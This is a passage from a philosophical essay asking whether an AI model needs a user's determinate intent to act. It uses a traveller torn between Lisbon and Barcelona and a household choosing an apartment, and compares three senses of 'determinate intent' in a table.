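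The critics are right that intent is usually incomplete, as the traveller's is even for one weekend. But an assistant doesn't have to remove every ambiguity before it acts. It can stop asking once some action would be acceptable whatever the answers to the remaining questions. If the traveller says "somewhere warm", she hasn't defined "warm", but Lisbon and Barcelona in May may both qualify on any reasonable definition.

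Reflection would not necessarily produce a determinate intent either. The traveller might settle on Lisbon or Barcelona after equally careful thought. In that case, what she would want after reflection is as open as what she wants now.

The critics' case is strongest when people give instructions together. If the four residents haven't agreed on a rule for choosing an apartment, and the possible rules lead to different apartments, there may be no fact about which one the household wants, even if each resident has a complete ranking. An assistant that chose an apartment for them would also have to choose the rule, and so decide how much each resident's wishes count.

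### Three answers compared

Whether an assistant needs determinate intent only for unsettled details depends on what "determinate intent" means.

| Meaning | Two identical rooms | Lisbon or Barcelona |
|---|---|---|
| there is one option that she wants | unnecessary | necessary for booking the city she wants, but missing |
| there is a fact about which options would satisfy her | necessary and present | necessary for booking what she wants, but missing if only the best city would satisfy her |
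| at least one action is definitely acceptable to her | necessary and present | necessary, and present if she would accept a step such as holding both fares |

The original argument is sound only if determinate intent means wanting a single option. On that reading, its conclusion is correct but not very useful, because it requires something the torn traveller can't yet provide. It also leaves out what the assistant can do in the meantime.

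An assistant needs determinate intent for neither kind of detail if determinate intent means that every detail has one intended option. Hardly any request could meet that standard, and the assistant can still pick a room and, if the traveller wants it to, a city. But it is entitled to pick a room only because she is indifferent among the rooms, and to pick a city only because she wants it to decide or would be content with either. Without such facts about her preferences, picking would disregard her wishes.

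The most defensible answer is that an assistant needs determinate facts about the user both when she is indifferent about a detail and when her preference is unsettled, but the facts differ. If she is indifferent, the options must be equally good to her and fall within her range. If her preference is unsettled, the assistant has to rely on other things she wants, which may include deciding for herself, keeping both options open or not paying 520 euros for a trip she could have had for 500.

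Those other preferences can be unsettled too. The traveller might be torn between the cities and also unsure whether she wants the assistant to decide. If both fares expire at midnight and she isn't answering her phone, waiting is also a choice, because it would lose both fares. There may be no fact about whether she would prefer that to having the assistant pick a city.
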